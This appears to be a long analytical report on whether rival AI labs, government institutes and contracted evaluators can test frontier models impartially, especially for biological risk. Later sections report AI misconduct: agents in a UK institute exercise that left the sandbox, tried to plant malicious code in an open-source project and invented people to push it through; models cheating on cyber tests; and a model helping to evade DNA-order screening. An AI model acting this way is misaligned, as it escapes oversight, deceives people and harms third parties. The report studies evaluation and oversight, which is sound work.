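which is the same as δ ≥ g/(g + b). With g = 3 and b = 1, δ must be at least 0.75. At δ = 0.5, future leniency is worth only 1, so the company publishes. At δ = 0.9 it is worth 9, and the company stays quiet.

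The required δ depends only on the ratio of g to b, so it stays the same if both become ten times as large. Legal liability could raise both, since it makes a documented warning more damaging to the rival and gentle treatment more valuable to the company itself. Even if liability raised b from 1 to 3 and left g at 3, leniency would need a δ of only 0.5.

The weight δ includes the chance that another round happens. Suppose a company values next year's results at 95% of this year's but sees only a 50% chance of another exchange. Then δ is 0.475, and future leniency is worth about 0.9b. The company therefore benefits from publishing an adverse finding if it gains more than that, which is slightly less than the value of one round of gentle treatment. Drawing the pairs at random from a larger group of companies would also lower δ.

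The 2025 exchange was a pilot with no guaranteed successor, so the model predicts little leniency. The fairly frank reports fit that prediction, but they also fit the simpler explanation that the researchers on both sides wanted to do good work. One exchange isn't enough to distinguish between these explanations. A permanent agreement would have increased the pressure to be lenient, even though it sounds like a more serious commitment to safety.

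Leniency is harder to sustain when a rival forgives quickly. If a company publishes and its rival withholds lenient treatment for only three rounds, the company loses b(δ + δ² + δ³). With b = 1, this loss is below 3 for any δ under 1, so when g = 3, the company always gains more from publishing than it loses.

The risk of exposure has a similar effect. Let c be the expected cost per round of going easy, because an independent tester might later find the danger and embarrass the company that missed it. If companies avoid this cost by reporting honestly, the condition becomes

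g ≤ (δb − c)/(1 − δ)

At δ = 0.8 and b = 1, the right-hand side is 4 without any risk of exposure, so a company that could gain 3 by publishing stays quiet. If c is 0.3, the right-hand side falls to 2.5 and the company publishes. So even an occasional outside check could end a lenient arrangement between rivals.

The game assumes that a company can recognise leniency when it receives it, but a favourable report may mean only that the model is safe. It also leaves out unfair retaliation, which could make honest testers more cautious than these numbers suggest. Nobody has measured g, b or δ for AI companies, so the formula can show which arrangements are risky but not how much leniency to expect from any of them.

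### Peer review among accounting firms

Accounting is a useful comparison because competing firms checked each other for decades. From the late 1970s, US firms that audited listed companies had another accounting firm review their quality controls, usually every three years. The firm under review chose and paid its reviewer. After the Enron and WorldCom scandals, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 gave the job to a new public inspector, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB).

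*The credibility of self-regulation* (Hilary and Lennox, 2005) examined whether the reviewers' opinions gave clients credible information. Firms gained clients after a clean opinion and lost them after a modified or adverse one. If reviewers had been lenient towards everyone, clients would have had little reason to act on the opinions.

Clients could have reacted to the embarrassment of a bad opinion rather than to a real difference in quality. Casterella, Jensen and Knechel (2009) addressed this in *Is Self-Regulated Peer Review Effective at Signaling Audit Quality?*, using data from an insurer of small and medium-sized accounting firms. Firms whose reviewers had found more weaknesses were more likely to face malpractice claims. The reviews therefore contained real information, at least about firms of that size.

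The largest accounting firms resemble the leading AI companies more closely, because there are few of them and they compete for the same clients. In January 2002, weeks after Enron's bankruptcy, its auditor Arthur Andersen announced that Deloitte & Touche had given it a clean review. The case shows that a favourable report from a major competitor may offer little protection. It doesn't prove that Deloitte was lenient, because the review covered Andersen's quality controls as a whole, and a sound system can still produce a disastrous audit.

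*Auditing the auditors* (Lennox and Pittman, 2010) found that after the PCAOB took over, clients did not appear to treat its inspection reports as useful signals of quality. One likely reason is that the new reports disclosed less. They gave no overall verdict, and the PCAOB kept its criticisms of a firm's quality controls confidential if the firm fixed the problems within a year.

The public inspector may well have been stricter than the competitors it replaced. But outsiders could learn less from it, because a clear verdict from a reviewer with a conflict of interest can be more informative than a neutral report with the main findings removed. Similarly, replacing a peer AI company with a neutral tester will help readers only if the tester can publish its conclusions.

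Peer review in accounting is an imperfect test of whether companies that repeatedly evaluate each other are lenient because they expect leniency in return. The profession's standards have barred two firms from reviewing each other, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic did evaluate each other. Accounting firms can also choose their reviewers, which could make reviewers lenient even when they expect no favour in return.

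### Two-way ratings on eBay and Airbnb

Online marketplaces offer much more data on retaliation. On eBay, buyers and sellers used to rate each other publicly, and a seller could wait for the buyer's rating before giving one. *Engineering Trust* (Bolton, Greiner and Ockenfels, 2013) studied this using eBay's ratings and laboratory experiments. It found that people answered good ratings with good ones and bad with bad, which distorted the information that later customers relied on.

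In 2008, eBay stopped sellers from leaving negative ratings for buyers. Klein, Lambertz and Stahl (2016), in *Market Transparency, Adverse Selection, and Moral Hazard*, found that buyers became more satisfied afterwards and that no more sellers left the site than before. They concluded that sellers had started to behave better once buyers could criticise them safely.

Airbnb kept two-way reviews but tried publishing them simultaneously. In a 2014 experiment, it hid reviews from some hosts and guests until both had submitted theirs or the review period had ended. For the others, each review appeared immediately. *Reciprocity and Unveiling in Two-Sided Reputation Systems* (Fradkin, Grewal and Holtz, 2021) found that hiding the reviews reduced retaliation and the exchange of favours, and that ratings fell as a result. People also wrote more reviews, perhaps because they wanted to see what the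 other side had written.

This is good evidence that simultaneous publication reduces retaliation within a single exchange. But the improvement was modest, and the researchers found no sign that the more honest reviews helped guests avoid bad listings.

OpenAI and Anthropic published their assessments of each other on the same day, and Anthropic describes the assessments as simultaneous. This should have kept either company from replying to a harsh public report within the same round. Same-day publication works less well if the companies exchange drafts first, because each can then soften or sharpen its report in response. Exchanging drafts does let the tested company point out errors. A company could keep most of that benefit by depositing its complete results with a third party before it sees the other's draft, so that any later change is visible.

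Simultaneous publication also doesn't remove the incentive to be lenient now in return for leniency in the next round. A host and a guest have little reason to build up goodwill because they will probably never meet again, whereas two AI companies know who tested them and can remember it for years. In the repeated game, they could publish every report at the same moment and still be lenient for as long as future favours were worth more than g.

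### Peer review among nuclear operators

Nuclear power is the most often cited success of peer review between companies. After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, US operators set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Its teams, which include staff from other operators, visit each plant, watch people work and compare what they see with the industry's best practice. Operators founded a worldwide equivalent in 1989, three years after the Chernobyl disaster.

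The title of Rees's (1994) book on INPO, *Hostages of Each Other*, describes the arrangement. An accident at one plant could turn the public and regulators against all of them, so an operator that went easy on a dangerous plant put its own business at risk. This gave every operator a strong interest in finding its neighbour's mistakes. Most US electricity companies also had regional monopolies at the time, so an operator could not win a neighbour's customers by calling its plant unsafe, which made g very small.

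INPO also had support that an agreement between two AI companies would lack. It had permanent staff, so a review did not depend only on colleagues who might expect a favour. It shared its ratings with the industry's chief executives, who did not want to come last in front of their peers, and a poor rating could raise a plant's insurance costs. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission could close a plant that ignored INPO's criticism.

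The Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania shows how much this last power mattered. INPO criticised the plant's management for years, but too little changed. In 1987 the commission ordered the plant to shut down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then sent a severe assessment of the company's leadership, and the top executives soon left. Rees treats the case as evidence of INPO's influence, but private criticism from peers had not been enough before the regulator stepped in.

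INPO's contribution to plant safety is hard to measure because regulation, training and equipment all changed after Three Mile Island. INPO also keeps its plant ratings confidential, so outsiders can't easily compare them with later incidents. The secrecy probably encourages operators to speak openly, but it also means the public has to take the system's success partly on trust.

AI companies also have some shared interest in preventing a disaster. If one company's model helped someone carry out a biological attack, governments would probably restrict its competitors as well. But AI companies compete directly for customers and staff, so g is probably much larger than it was for the electricity companies. Fear of a shared disaster discourages leniency but does little to prevent exaggeration. Keeping reviews private, as the nuclear industry does, would reduce the commercial value of an adverse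 finding, but it would also hide the finding from governments and customers who may need it.

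## Government institutes as replicators

A government institute has no model to sell and expects no favourable report in return for writing one, so it lacks most of a rival's reasons to overstate or understate a model's risks. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) both test leading developers' models. CAISI belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department. The department set it up in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and renamed it in June 2025, according to The Daily Signal's *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (2026). By October 2026 its name had changed again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, but its evaluations carry the CAISI name.

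### Access, knowledge and equal treatment

CAISI gets access to closed models through voluntary agreements. It has had agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic since 2024 and added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. The agreements cover tests before and after release. Developers may supply versions with reduced or no safeguards, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing*. The UK institute has similar access and can switch off developers' misuse filters as what it calls a "trusted testing partner". OpenAI and Anthropic gave each other less access in 2025.

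Institutes can also use knowledge that companies lack. In *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?*, Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues write that a test of whether a model could help a novice engineer a pathogen might draw on classified data about existing engineered pathogens. They add that much biological evaluation work, such as testing how well a model troubleshoots laboratory methods, needs no security clearance. Classified knowledge therefore helps more with choosing which abilities to worry about than with running most of the tests.

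A third advantage is that an institute can run the same test on several companies' models, putting equal effort into each. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Every Frontier Model Cheated* (2026) reports that AISI ran 475 tests on each of five leading models in a July 2026 cyber study and found that all five tried to cheat. OpenAI did not put equal effort into each model when it compared gpt-oss with its rivals.

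A small budget limits what the American institute can do. It gets $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News. Underfunded elicitation makes every model look safer than it is, regardless of which company built it.

### The joint test of o1

In late 2024 the two institutes tested OpenAI's o1 before its release and shared their findings with the company. They ran separate tests and compared o1 with two other OpenAI models and two versions of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. According to US AISI and UK AISI's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*, o1 did about as well as the best of these models on the American institute's multiple-choice questions about biology research tasks. Access to bioinformatics software raised its scores, mostly on questions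 about DNA and protein sequences.

The UK institute tested biology too but did not publish its findings. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the institutes agreed on the subject where agreement would have mattered most. They can compare some of the other results:

| Test | Institute | o1 | Best reference model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 public cyber challenges | US | 45% | 35% |
| Cyber challenges at "apprentice" level | UK | 36% | 46% |
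| Improving machine-learning models | US | 48% | 49% |
| Software engineering | UK | 50% | 67% |
| General reasoning | UK | 57% | 58% |

On cyber tasks, o1 scored ten points higher than the best reference model in the US institute's tests and ten points lower in the UK institute's. The choice of tasks most likely explains the difference. In the US tests, o1 solved 18 challenges and the best reference model solved 14, and three of the challenges o1 solved were cryptography problems that no other model solved. The UK institute used a different set of 47 challenges, 32 of them private. The version of o1 that both institutes tested also had trouble using tools, and both adapted their software to help it recover from errors.

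Neither institute had an obvious reason to favour or harm o1, yet they ranked it in opposite ways. So when a peer company's result differs from the developer's own, the difference alone is weak evidence of bias.

The institutes worked together again in July 2026, on Moonshot AI's Kimi K3. This time they published one shared set of results, covering only cyber abilities, in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Because they pooled their results, readers can't see whether the two teams agreed. The one small check on consistency is Z.ai's open-weight model GLM-5.2, which scored 24% on a test of writing software exploits, two weeks after CAISI reported 21.4% for it on the same benchmark. That difference is small compared with Kimi K3's eight-point lead over GLM-5.2.

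The text of the Kimi K3 assessment doesn't name the American models used for comparison. In a simulated attack on a company network, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of 32 steps, while "the most cyber-capable U.S. models" averaged 28.5. Readers can't tell which American company's model is more dangerous, whether the average hides a weak performer, or how the figure compares with what each company published about its own model. Only Moonshot AI's result is reported under the company's name. If biological evaluations were reported the same way, outsiders couldn't check a developer's claim that its model falls below a threshold.

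### CAISI's reports on Chinese models

The Trump administration's AI Action Plan directs CAISI to publish evaluations of leading Chinese models. Its first large report of this kind, in September 2025, covered DeepSeek. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* quotes Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, who introduced the report as an evaluation of "American vs. adversary AI" and said it showed that relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted". Few companies would favor one side so openly when evaluating a peer's models.

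The report compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. When testers used a common jailbreak, DeepSeek's most secure model answered 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American reference models. CAISI also measured how often models repeated misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives. A Chinese model will almost inevitably do worse on that test, and NIST's summary lists no equivalent test for narratives that suit the US government.

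In *The Demonization of DeepSeek*, Hartford objected that CAISI had not tested older American models, and that OpenAI's gpt-oss was also very easy to jailbreak. The first objection is fair for judging whether DeepSeek was unusually careless for its stage of development, but it matters less to someone choosing between the models available in September 2025. On the second, CAISI did include gpt-oss among its four American models, but a single figure for "U.S. reference models" can hide one model's weak result.

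Cisco's earlier test also found DeepSeek's safeguards poor, but GPT-4o blocked only 14% of harmful requests in the same test. *Delving into the Dangers of DeepSeek*, published by the American think tank CSIS, gives GPT-4o's blocking rate as 86%, which appears to be the share of requests that got through. The mistake was probably accidental, but it made the American model look much safer than it was.

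CAISI's later reports are plainer. In December 2025, it published a report on Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking with a table of scores on eight capability benchmarks but no biological test. CAISI concluded that the model "still lags behind leading U.S. models", which was true of most of the scores. But Kimi K2 Thinking also beat gpt-oss on seven of the eight tests, beat Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 on three, and came first on one of the mathematics tests. CAISI probably would not have published that table if it were bending its numbers to suit American companies. The summary's emphasis is still a concern, because many readers read no further.

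### The biological comparison for GLM-5.2

CAISI did publish a biological result in July 2026. It asked GLM-5.2 a private set of sensitive biological questions and found that the model answered more of them, and in more detail, than the American models tested, though it answered fewer than other Chinese models. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) explains that the benchmark measures compliance and detail, and doesn't check whether the answers are correct. The result therefore concerns GLM-5.2's safeguards and doesn't show how capable the model is in biology.

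The models did not run under the same conditions in every test:

| Test | American models | Chinese open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | Trained refusals on, outside filters off | Trained refusals on, no outside filters |
| Safeguards | Trained refusals on, outside filters on | Trained refusals on, no outside filters |

CAISI includes the second row because it matches what users get. Customers of OpenAI or Anthropic get models with filters, while someone who runs GLM-5.2 on their own computers gets no filters. This is a sensible way to compare the products as people use them.

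CAISI's safeguard tests are a poor way to compare how carefully American and Chinese developers train their models to refuse. The American models tested were GPT-5.5 and several versions of Claude Opus, which are all closed, while the Chinese models were all open-weight. The gap between their results could therefore come from the developers' care, the release of the weights, or both. CAISI could have separated the two factors by adding an American open-weight model, as it did with gpt-oss in 2025. It could also have run the biological questions on the American models with their filters off, since it already had such versions for the capability tests. Either change would probably have narrowed the gap, but it's unclear by how much.

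CAISI took more care in measuring GLM-5.2's capabilities than many rivals would. It used Z.ai's recommended settings, with maximum reasoning. For the mathematics tests, it used a custom prompt from Z.ai, without which the scores were 5–10% lower. It also reproduced two of Z.ai's benchmark results to check that the model was running properly. The reviewers of antipsychotic drug trials proposed a similar approach when they suggested asking a competitor how to dose its drug.

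One weakness remains. CAISI did not remove any model's trained refusals, so the capability scores may understate what an attacker could get from GLM-5.2.

National interest can bias a finding about a foreign model in two directions. A government benefits if Chinese models look less capable when it wants to sell American AI abroad, and if they look more dangerous when it wants to restrict them. The Commerce Department, CAISI's parent, has considered putting several Chinese AI companies on its trade blacklist, according to Straight Arrow News' *Third AI leader out in a year*. The two aims conflict in biology, where a model that knows too little can't be very dangerous. A report can still serve both by finding that a model is less capable and poorly safeguarded, as CAISI found for DeepSeek. Anthropic had reported much the same about DeepSeek's R1 models, but its commercial interest makes its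 agreement weaker evidence than an uninvolved tester's would be.

### AISI's report on Anthropic and OpenAI

The British institute, AISI, has published an unflattering report on models from both OpenAI and Anthropic. The report is a useful test of the institute's even-handedness, although it concerns hacking rather than biology. In July 2026, AISI was comparing two simulated computer networks by having agents running on seven AI models attack them. In 10 of the 122 runs, agents went onto the live internet and acted against real people and organisations. In the worst case, an agent tried to slip malicious code into an open-source project and invented people to press for its approval.

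AISI's *Incident Report* attributes 17 of the 19 actions to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Those counts exaggerate the difference, because Mythos 5 had more runs and a single run could produce several actions. Mythos 5 misbehaved in 9 of its 43 runs (21%) and GPT-5.6 Sol in 1 of its 35 (3%). If the runs had been independent, chance would leave GPT-5.6 Sol with at most one of the ten bad runs only about 2% of the time. They were not independent, because one agent left instructions and accounts online that later agents found and used. The figures are decent evidence that Mythos 5 behaved worse in this exercise, but weak evidence about how the two models differ elsewhere.

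AISI had its own reputation to protect, because it had given the agents open internet access without live monitoring, and in some runs a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that it could not solve the task within the rules. AISI could easily have blamed a deceptive model, but it listed its own mistakes, wrote that its design choices had partly enabled the behaviour, and said it intended to have METR review the incident. It also warned that it could not be sure when the agents understood that their actions were real. In the statement quoted in Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing*, Anthropic did not attack the report and said it looked forward to learning more from the institute.

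The report seems to treat the two companies fairly. It is less fair to the developers of the other five models, which took none of the 19 actions in 44 combined runs. AISI's public account doesn't name those models, so their developers get no credit, and readers can't judge whether the models were better behaved or just not capable enough to take such actions.

### Customers, disputes and voluntary access

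Governments also buy AI. According to NIST, CAISI has an agreement with the General Services Administration, which handles federal purchasing, to support the evaluation of AI that agencies may buy. A buyer wants to know about faults before it signs a contract. Once agencies depend on a model, an adverse finding becomes awkward for the government too, which could bias evaluations towards finding its main suppliers' models safe. This effect should be weaker for biological tests than for reliability tests, because an office that uses a model to draft letters can keep doing so regardless of what information the model can provide about viruses.

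Disputes between a government and a company could have the opposite effect. In February 2026, the Pentagon stopped using Claude and labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk after the company refused to let the Pentagon use its models for autonomous weapons or domestic surveillance. Hours later, OpenAI announced a deal to provide models for classified networks, according to Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows*. In June, the Commerce Department cited national security when it told Anthropic to block foreign users from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, its strongest models at the time, Straight Arrow News reports. A report that Anthropic's models were unusually dangerous would have been convenient for officials in that department.

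There is no public sign that CAISI's staff wrote one. The administration also put pressure on OpenAI, not just Anthropic, and that same month OpenAI responded by limiting the first release of GPT-5.6 to organisations the government had vetted, according to Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026). The risk is still real, because comparing OpenAI with Anthropic is supposed to be the easy case for an American institute.

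Voluntary access protects American developers but not Chinese ones. A company that dislikes a report can decline to renew its agreement or offer a more restricted version of its next model. This gives an institute some reason to evaluate closed models leniently, which makes them look safer. CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's models from a public website and ran them on its own servers, so Z.ai and DeepSeek had no access to withdraw. The UK institute depends on American companies and, to some extent, on the US government, which can restrict what those companies export. The institute was still running Mythos 5 in late July, weeks after the Commerce Department's order.

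### Political direction and staff

In June 2026, Trump administration officials told CAISI to pause its public reports while they carried out a new executive order on AI, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which relayed a Wall Street Journal story. Senator Budd, a Republican, wrote to the White House asking it to let CAISI keep publishing where possible, and praised the centre for publicly comparing Chinese and American models (Budd, 2026).

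The reports on GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3, both Chinese models, still came out in July. ABC News reported that the centre had stopped publishing its research by November. If officials release reports on foreign models and withhold those on domestic ones, the public will get a biased picture even if each report is accurate. American models will look safer only because their faults weren't published. Selective publication distorted the record of drug trials in the same way. Two reports are too few to prove that this was the policy, and security is a plausible reason for keeping some results on the strongest American models private.

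The White House has also become more involved in managing the centre. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that three senior officials would begin answering to the White House's science and cyber directors. The official explanation was poor coordination with the Commerce Department. Some observers hope the move will bring more money and influence, while critics fear that officials could alter or tone down findings to please the technology industry.

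Part of the government's work has no outside check. Under the June order, the director of the National Security Agency helps set the classified standard for advanced cyber ability and then decides which models meet it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) points out that no outsider can catch a mistake. The order's classified tests cover cyber abilities, but a classified biological test run the same way would have the same flaw. In August, the administration finished a voluntary framework for testing advanced models, but it had not released the framework by September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

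Staff can have conflicts of interest too. Institutes need people who know how to elicit a model's abilities, and many of them have worked for developers or hope to. They could be lenient towards a former employer out of loyalty or because they own its shares, or towards a company they want to work for. A tester who left on bad terms might be too harsh. Straight Arrow News reports that in April 2026 the administration pushed out CAISI's new director, Collin Burns, after four days because of his ties to Anthropic. His removal eliminated a possible bias in Anthropic's favour. But it came two months after the Pentagon's dispute with the company, and the remaining staff could reasonably have concluded that seeming friendly to Anthropic would hurt their careers. A rule keeping former employees away from tests of their old company's models would have dealt with the possible bias without giving staff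 that reason to worry.

### Domestic and foreign comparisons

The institutes' best defence is to publish their methods. Critics can object to the filters in the GLM-5.2 comparison only because CAISI described them in detail. Anthropic gave less detail about its methods when it criticised DeepSeek. But CAISI's biological questions are private, so Z.ai can't repeat that part of the comparison.

Joint tests could provide a stronger check if institutes with different national interests ran the same test separately and published both sets of results. In the o1 exercise, the institutes reported separate results but ran different tests, and the Kimi K3 exercise had a single pooled result. The UK and the US are also close allies, so their agreement about a Chinese model would be less convincing than agreement that included a country with no stake in either industry.

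CAISI is normally a more neutral judge of two American models than either developer. It gains nothing when one company wins a customer from the other, and both have signed similar agreements, so it can test both models without their filters. But it is neutral only while the government is on similar terms with both companies, which was not true of OpenAI and Anthropic for much of 2026. The British institute was the better judge between those two, though it would have a national interest in a test of London-based Google DeepMind.

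When CAISI compares an American model with a Chinese one, its position is much closer to that of a peer company. Its parent department promotes American AI and helps decide whether to restrict the Chinese competitor. CAISI's measurements have mostly held up so far, and results that went against its interest, such as Kimi K2 Thinking's first place in mathematics, deserve more trust. Its conclusion about GLM-5.2's biological safeguards needs the same scrutiny as a rival company's would, starting with why all the American models in the comparison were closed and had their filters on.

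## Contractors and non-profit evaluators as replicators

Independent evaluators, meaning contractors and non-profits that test AI models, have no rival product to sell and no national industry to promote. But they usually need something from the company they test, such as a fee, early access to the next model, another contract, or the goodwill of people their staff used to work with and may want to work for.

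These interests mostly encourage leniency, because an evaluator could lose its access over an adverse finding. A peer company, by contrast, can gain by publishing such a finding about a rival. Readers should therefore look for exaggeration when one developer criticises another, and for omissions when a contractor approves its client's model. Non-profits that work on AI risk may also have reason to exaggerate, because alarming results attract attention and their donors tend to worry about AI. Nobody has measured how much these incentives affect biological risk evaluations.

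The public record can become biased even if every evaluator is honest and under no pressure. Suppose five evaluators use slightly different methods and rate the same model's danger at 40, 45, 50, 55 and 60. If the developer knows how they tend to rate and always hires the one with the lowest rating, the public sees only the 40. Someone who checked that evaluator's work would find no mistake.

### Who pays and who writes the report

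SecureBio, METR and Accenture, a large consulting company, work under very different terms:

| Evaluator | Who pays | Who controls the text | What it discloses |
|---|---|---|---|
| SecureBio | Some developers cover its costs; it takes no money for other assessments | SecureBio, though developers can ask it to remove confidential business information | Funding, other conflicts of interest, which versions it tested, whether redactions affect its conclusions |
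| METR | Donors, plus a small European contract; developers supply free use of their models | METR, though developers can require some redactions | Conflicts of interest it could not remove, whether redactions affect its findings |
| Accenture | Anthropic | No standard yet | No standard yet |

SecureBio never accepts funding that depends on the results of its work. This rule prevents the crudest kind of bias, in which a company pays only for a favorable report, but a company can still pay in full for an unfavorable report and hire a different evaluator next time.

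METR avoids that problem by taking no money from AI companies. It also refuses donations made by employees of frontier AI companies or at their direction. It does accept "significant free tokens" (free use of the companies' models) for evaluations, research and engineering. Bot Mutiny reported that METR's team amounted to about two and a half full-time people during its eleven weeks at Anthropic in 2026, and that they used Anthropic's free tokens mostly for data analysis. If Anthropic withdrew the tokens, donors could probably pay for replacements, but they couldn't provide access to Anthropic's internal data.

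METR mainly studies whether developers could lose control of AI agents, so it isn't a substitute for SecureBio in biology. Its work closest to the subject was a commentary on OpenAI's gpt-oss tests. Its arrangements are still relevant because a biological evaluator could adopt them.

Commercial firms already do some of the biological work. In its 2025 report on Claude Opus 4, Anthropic credited Deloitte, SecureBio and another contractor, Signature Science, with helping develop a set of long virology tasks. Readers learned the results from Anthropic's report, so Anthropic chose the wording and context. SecureBio now publishes its own report or statement alongside the developer's where it considers disclosure appropriate, so that nobody takes its findings out of context.

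Unlike a small non-profit, a big consulting company can afford to lose a client. Accenture has clients in many industries and could survive without Anthropic. But it also helps businesses and governments deploy AI, so it benefits when its customers trust the models. According to *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026), Accenture is also the largest deployment of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool.

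Anthropic's agreement to pay Accenture directly seems at odds with its own criteria for evaluators. Anthropic made the agreement in September 2026, saying at the time that pooled or government funding would be better but that neither existed yet, as Stanciuc reported. A month later, it wrote that evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. The lack of other funding is a reasonable justification for a first contract, but a weaker one for a five-year plan in which each company expects to invest at least $1 billion.

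### The AEF-1 standard and SecureBio's own rules

Evaluators have tried to set common terms for themselves. The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of organisations that test models, has a standard called AEF-1, which SecureBio helped to write. SecureBio describes how it applies the standard in five areas:

- **Access.** It asks for versions close to the planned release and for versions without filters or safety training. If it thinks its access was insufficient, it reports this publicly.
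- **Conflicts of interest.** It discloses whether it received funding and allows no AI developer to control its research, through money or otherwise.
- **Autonomy.** It chooses the methods and controls the analysis and the writing of its public reports.
- **Methods and results.** It publishes which tests it ran, with which tools and settings, and on which versions of the model.
- **Sensitive information.** It withholds hazardous details and protected intellectual property, and states whether any redaction materially affects its conclusions.

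A developer sees the report before publication and can ask for confidential business information to be removed, but it has no authority to remove a result for being unfavourable. SecureBio decides which biological details are too hazardous to publish by using its BioTIER benchmark's list of requests that models should refuse, or by consulting people from universities, civil society and governments. The developer, which has the most reason to withhold information, therefore doesn't make that decision. It can still argue that an embarrassing setting is a trade secret, and SecureBio then has to judge whether it is.

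SecureBio also takes its own steps to stop developers from preparing for its tests. For each test, it keeps a private set of tasks and regularly runs models on both that set and the shared one. If a model scored 70% on the shared tasks and 50% on equally hard private ones, SecureBio would have good reason to suspect that the model had seen the shared tasks or trained on something very similar. SecureBio also puts unusual strings of text into its tests so that it can search for leaks. It gives developers only overall scores, which makes it hard for them to work out which tasks a model failed, and it forbids them to train on any part of a test.

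These precautions would help with a problem in reciprocal testing, which is that each company can see the other's questions as they arrive. But an outsider can't repeat a test whose tasks SecureBio keeps to itself, so anyone who doubts the result has to trust SecureBio or build a different test.

AEF-1 has the usual weakness of a professional code, in that evaluators wrote the rules and report on their own compliance. But it gives critics something specific to check, which Accenture and Anthropic lacked when they announced their partnership. Anthropic acknowledged in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that no standards existed for what evaluators working inside an AI company should see or how they should report their findings.

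### SecureBio's test of GPT-6.2 Astra

SecureBio's most recent assessment for OpenAI is a good example of what an evaluator can achieve with early access. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) gives these dates:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 26 October | SecureBio gets access to the unreleased model |
| 30 October | It gives OpenAI preliminary findings |
| 6 November | OpenAI supplies updated versions |
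| 13 November | SecureBio delivers its final report to OpenAI |
| 17 November | OpenAI releases the model |
| 2 December | SecureBio posts a public summary |

OpenAI gave SecureBio several versions of the same underlying model. One had all the safeguards planned for release, another had its biological filters switched off but kept its trained refusals, and a third had neither the filters nor the refusals. This access, which a peer company rarely gets, let SecureBio separate the model's knowledge from the effects of its trained refusals and filters.

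The model's abilities had not changed much. It scored about 61% on the Virology Capabilities Test after SecureBio excluded refusals, roughly three percentage points above GPT-6 Astra. Its results on the other knowledge tests were mixed. It scored far above the typical human expert on all of the tests.

The important finding was that the new model's trained refusals mostly failed when SecureBio asked it, as an agent, to get around the checks that DNA suppliers run on orders. With the filters off, earlier OpenAI models had refused every request in this test before release, while the new one refused only 2.1%. The new model sometimes replaced the dangerous part of the request with something harmless and then kept helping. SecureBio considered this less risky than full compliance but warned that the help might still transfer to a harmful case. After SecureBio reported the problem, OpenAI supplied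 a version that refused every request with its filters off.

The versions with full safeguards had refused all of these requests throughout the assessment, so ordinary users would probably not have received the help even without the fix. The fix restored a second layer of protection, which SecureBio said still mattered because someone might get past the filters with a jailbreak or OpenAI might switch them off for trusted customers.

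This is strong evidence that an outside evaluator can influence a release. SecureBio reported a specific fault within four days, and OpenAI supplied a corrected version a week later and released the model after that. An evaluator that started work on release day could have found the same fault, but only after customers had the model. OpenAI might have noticed the problem itself, although nothing in SecureBio's account suggests that it had.

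The case is much weaker evidence of independence, because the two organisations' interests never seriously conflicted. OpenAI could fix the fault quickly, and the episode reflects well on both. A harder test would be a fault that OpenAI couldn't fix without a long delay, or didn't want the public to know about. SecureBio has assessed at least four OpenAI models before release, including this one, and presumably hopes to assess the next. That relationship could make SecureBio lenient, but it also helped SecureBio recognise the fault, because it knew how earlier models had behaved on the same test.

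OpenAI also kept control over what to do about the results. It describes outside tests, including SecureBio's virology test, as a supplement to the evaluations it runs under its own safety policy. SecureBio could tell OpenAI that the refusals were weak, but it had no power to stop the launch.

SecureBio measured the improvement from 2.1% to 100% on the same test that had revealed the fault. A developer can fix the behaviour reported to it without fixing similar behaviour elsewhere, so the improvement doesn't show that the refusals now work in general. A result on private tasks of the same kind would be better evidence.

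### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

In autumn 2026, both companies went further by inviting evaluators to work inside them. On 18 September, Anthropic announced the Accenture agreement, which covers tests of Anthropic's models and safeguards. On 15 October, it announced that it had begun giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team's six members have company equipment, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's risk assessors.

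Anthropic can't veto METR's publications, but it can require redactions in categories agreed beforehand. *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026) lists customer data, legally privileged communications and information about model design among them. METR may state publicly whether it considers a redaction justified, as long as it doesn't reveal the redacted material. However, Anthropic decides what belongs in each category, as EconoTimes points out, so narrow categories give little protection if the company interprets them broadly. The heavily redacted assessment that METR published in November shows how much a company may want to remove, although METR did most of the work before Anthropic announced these terms.

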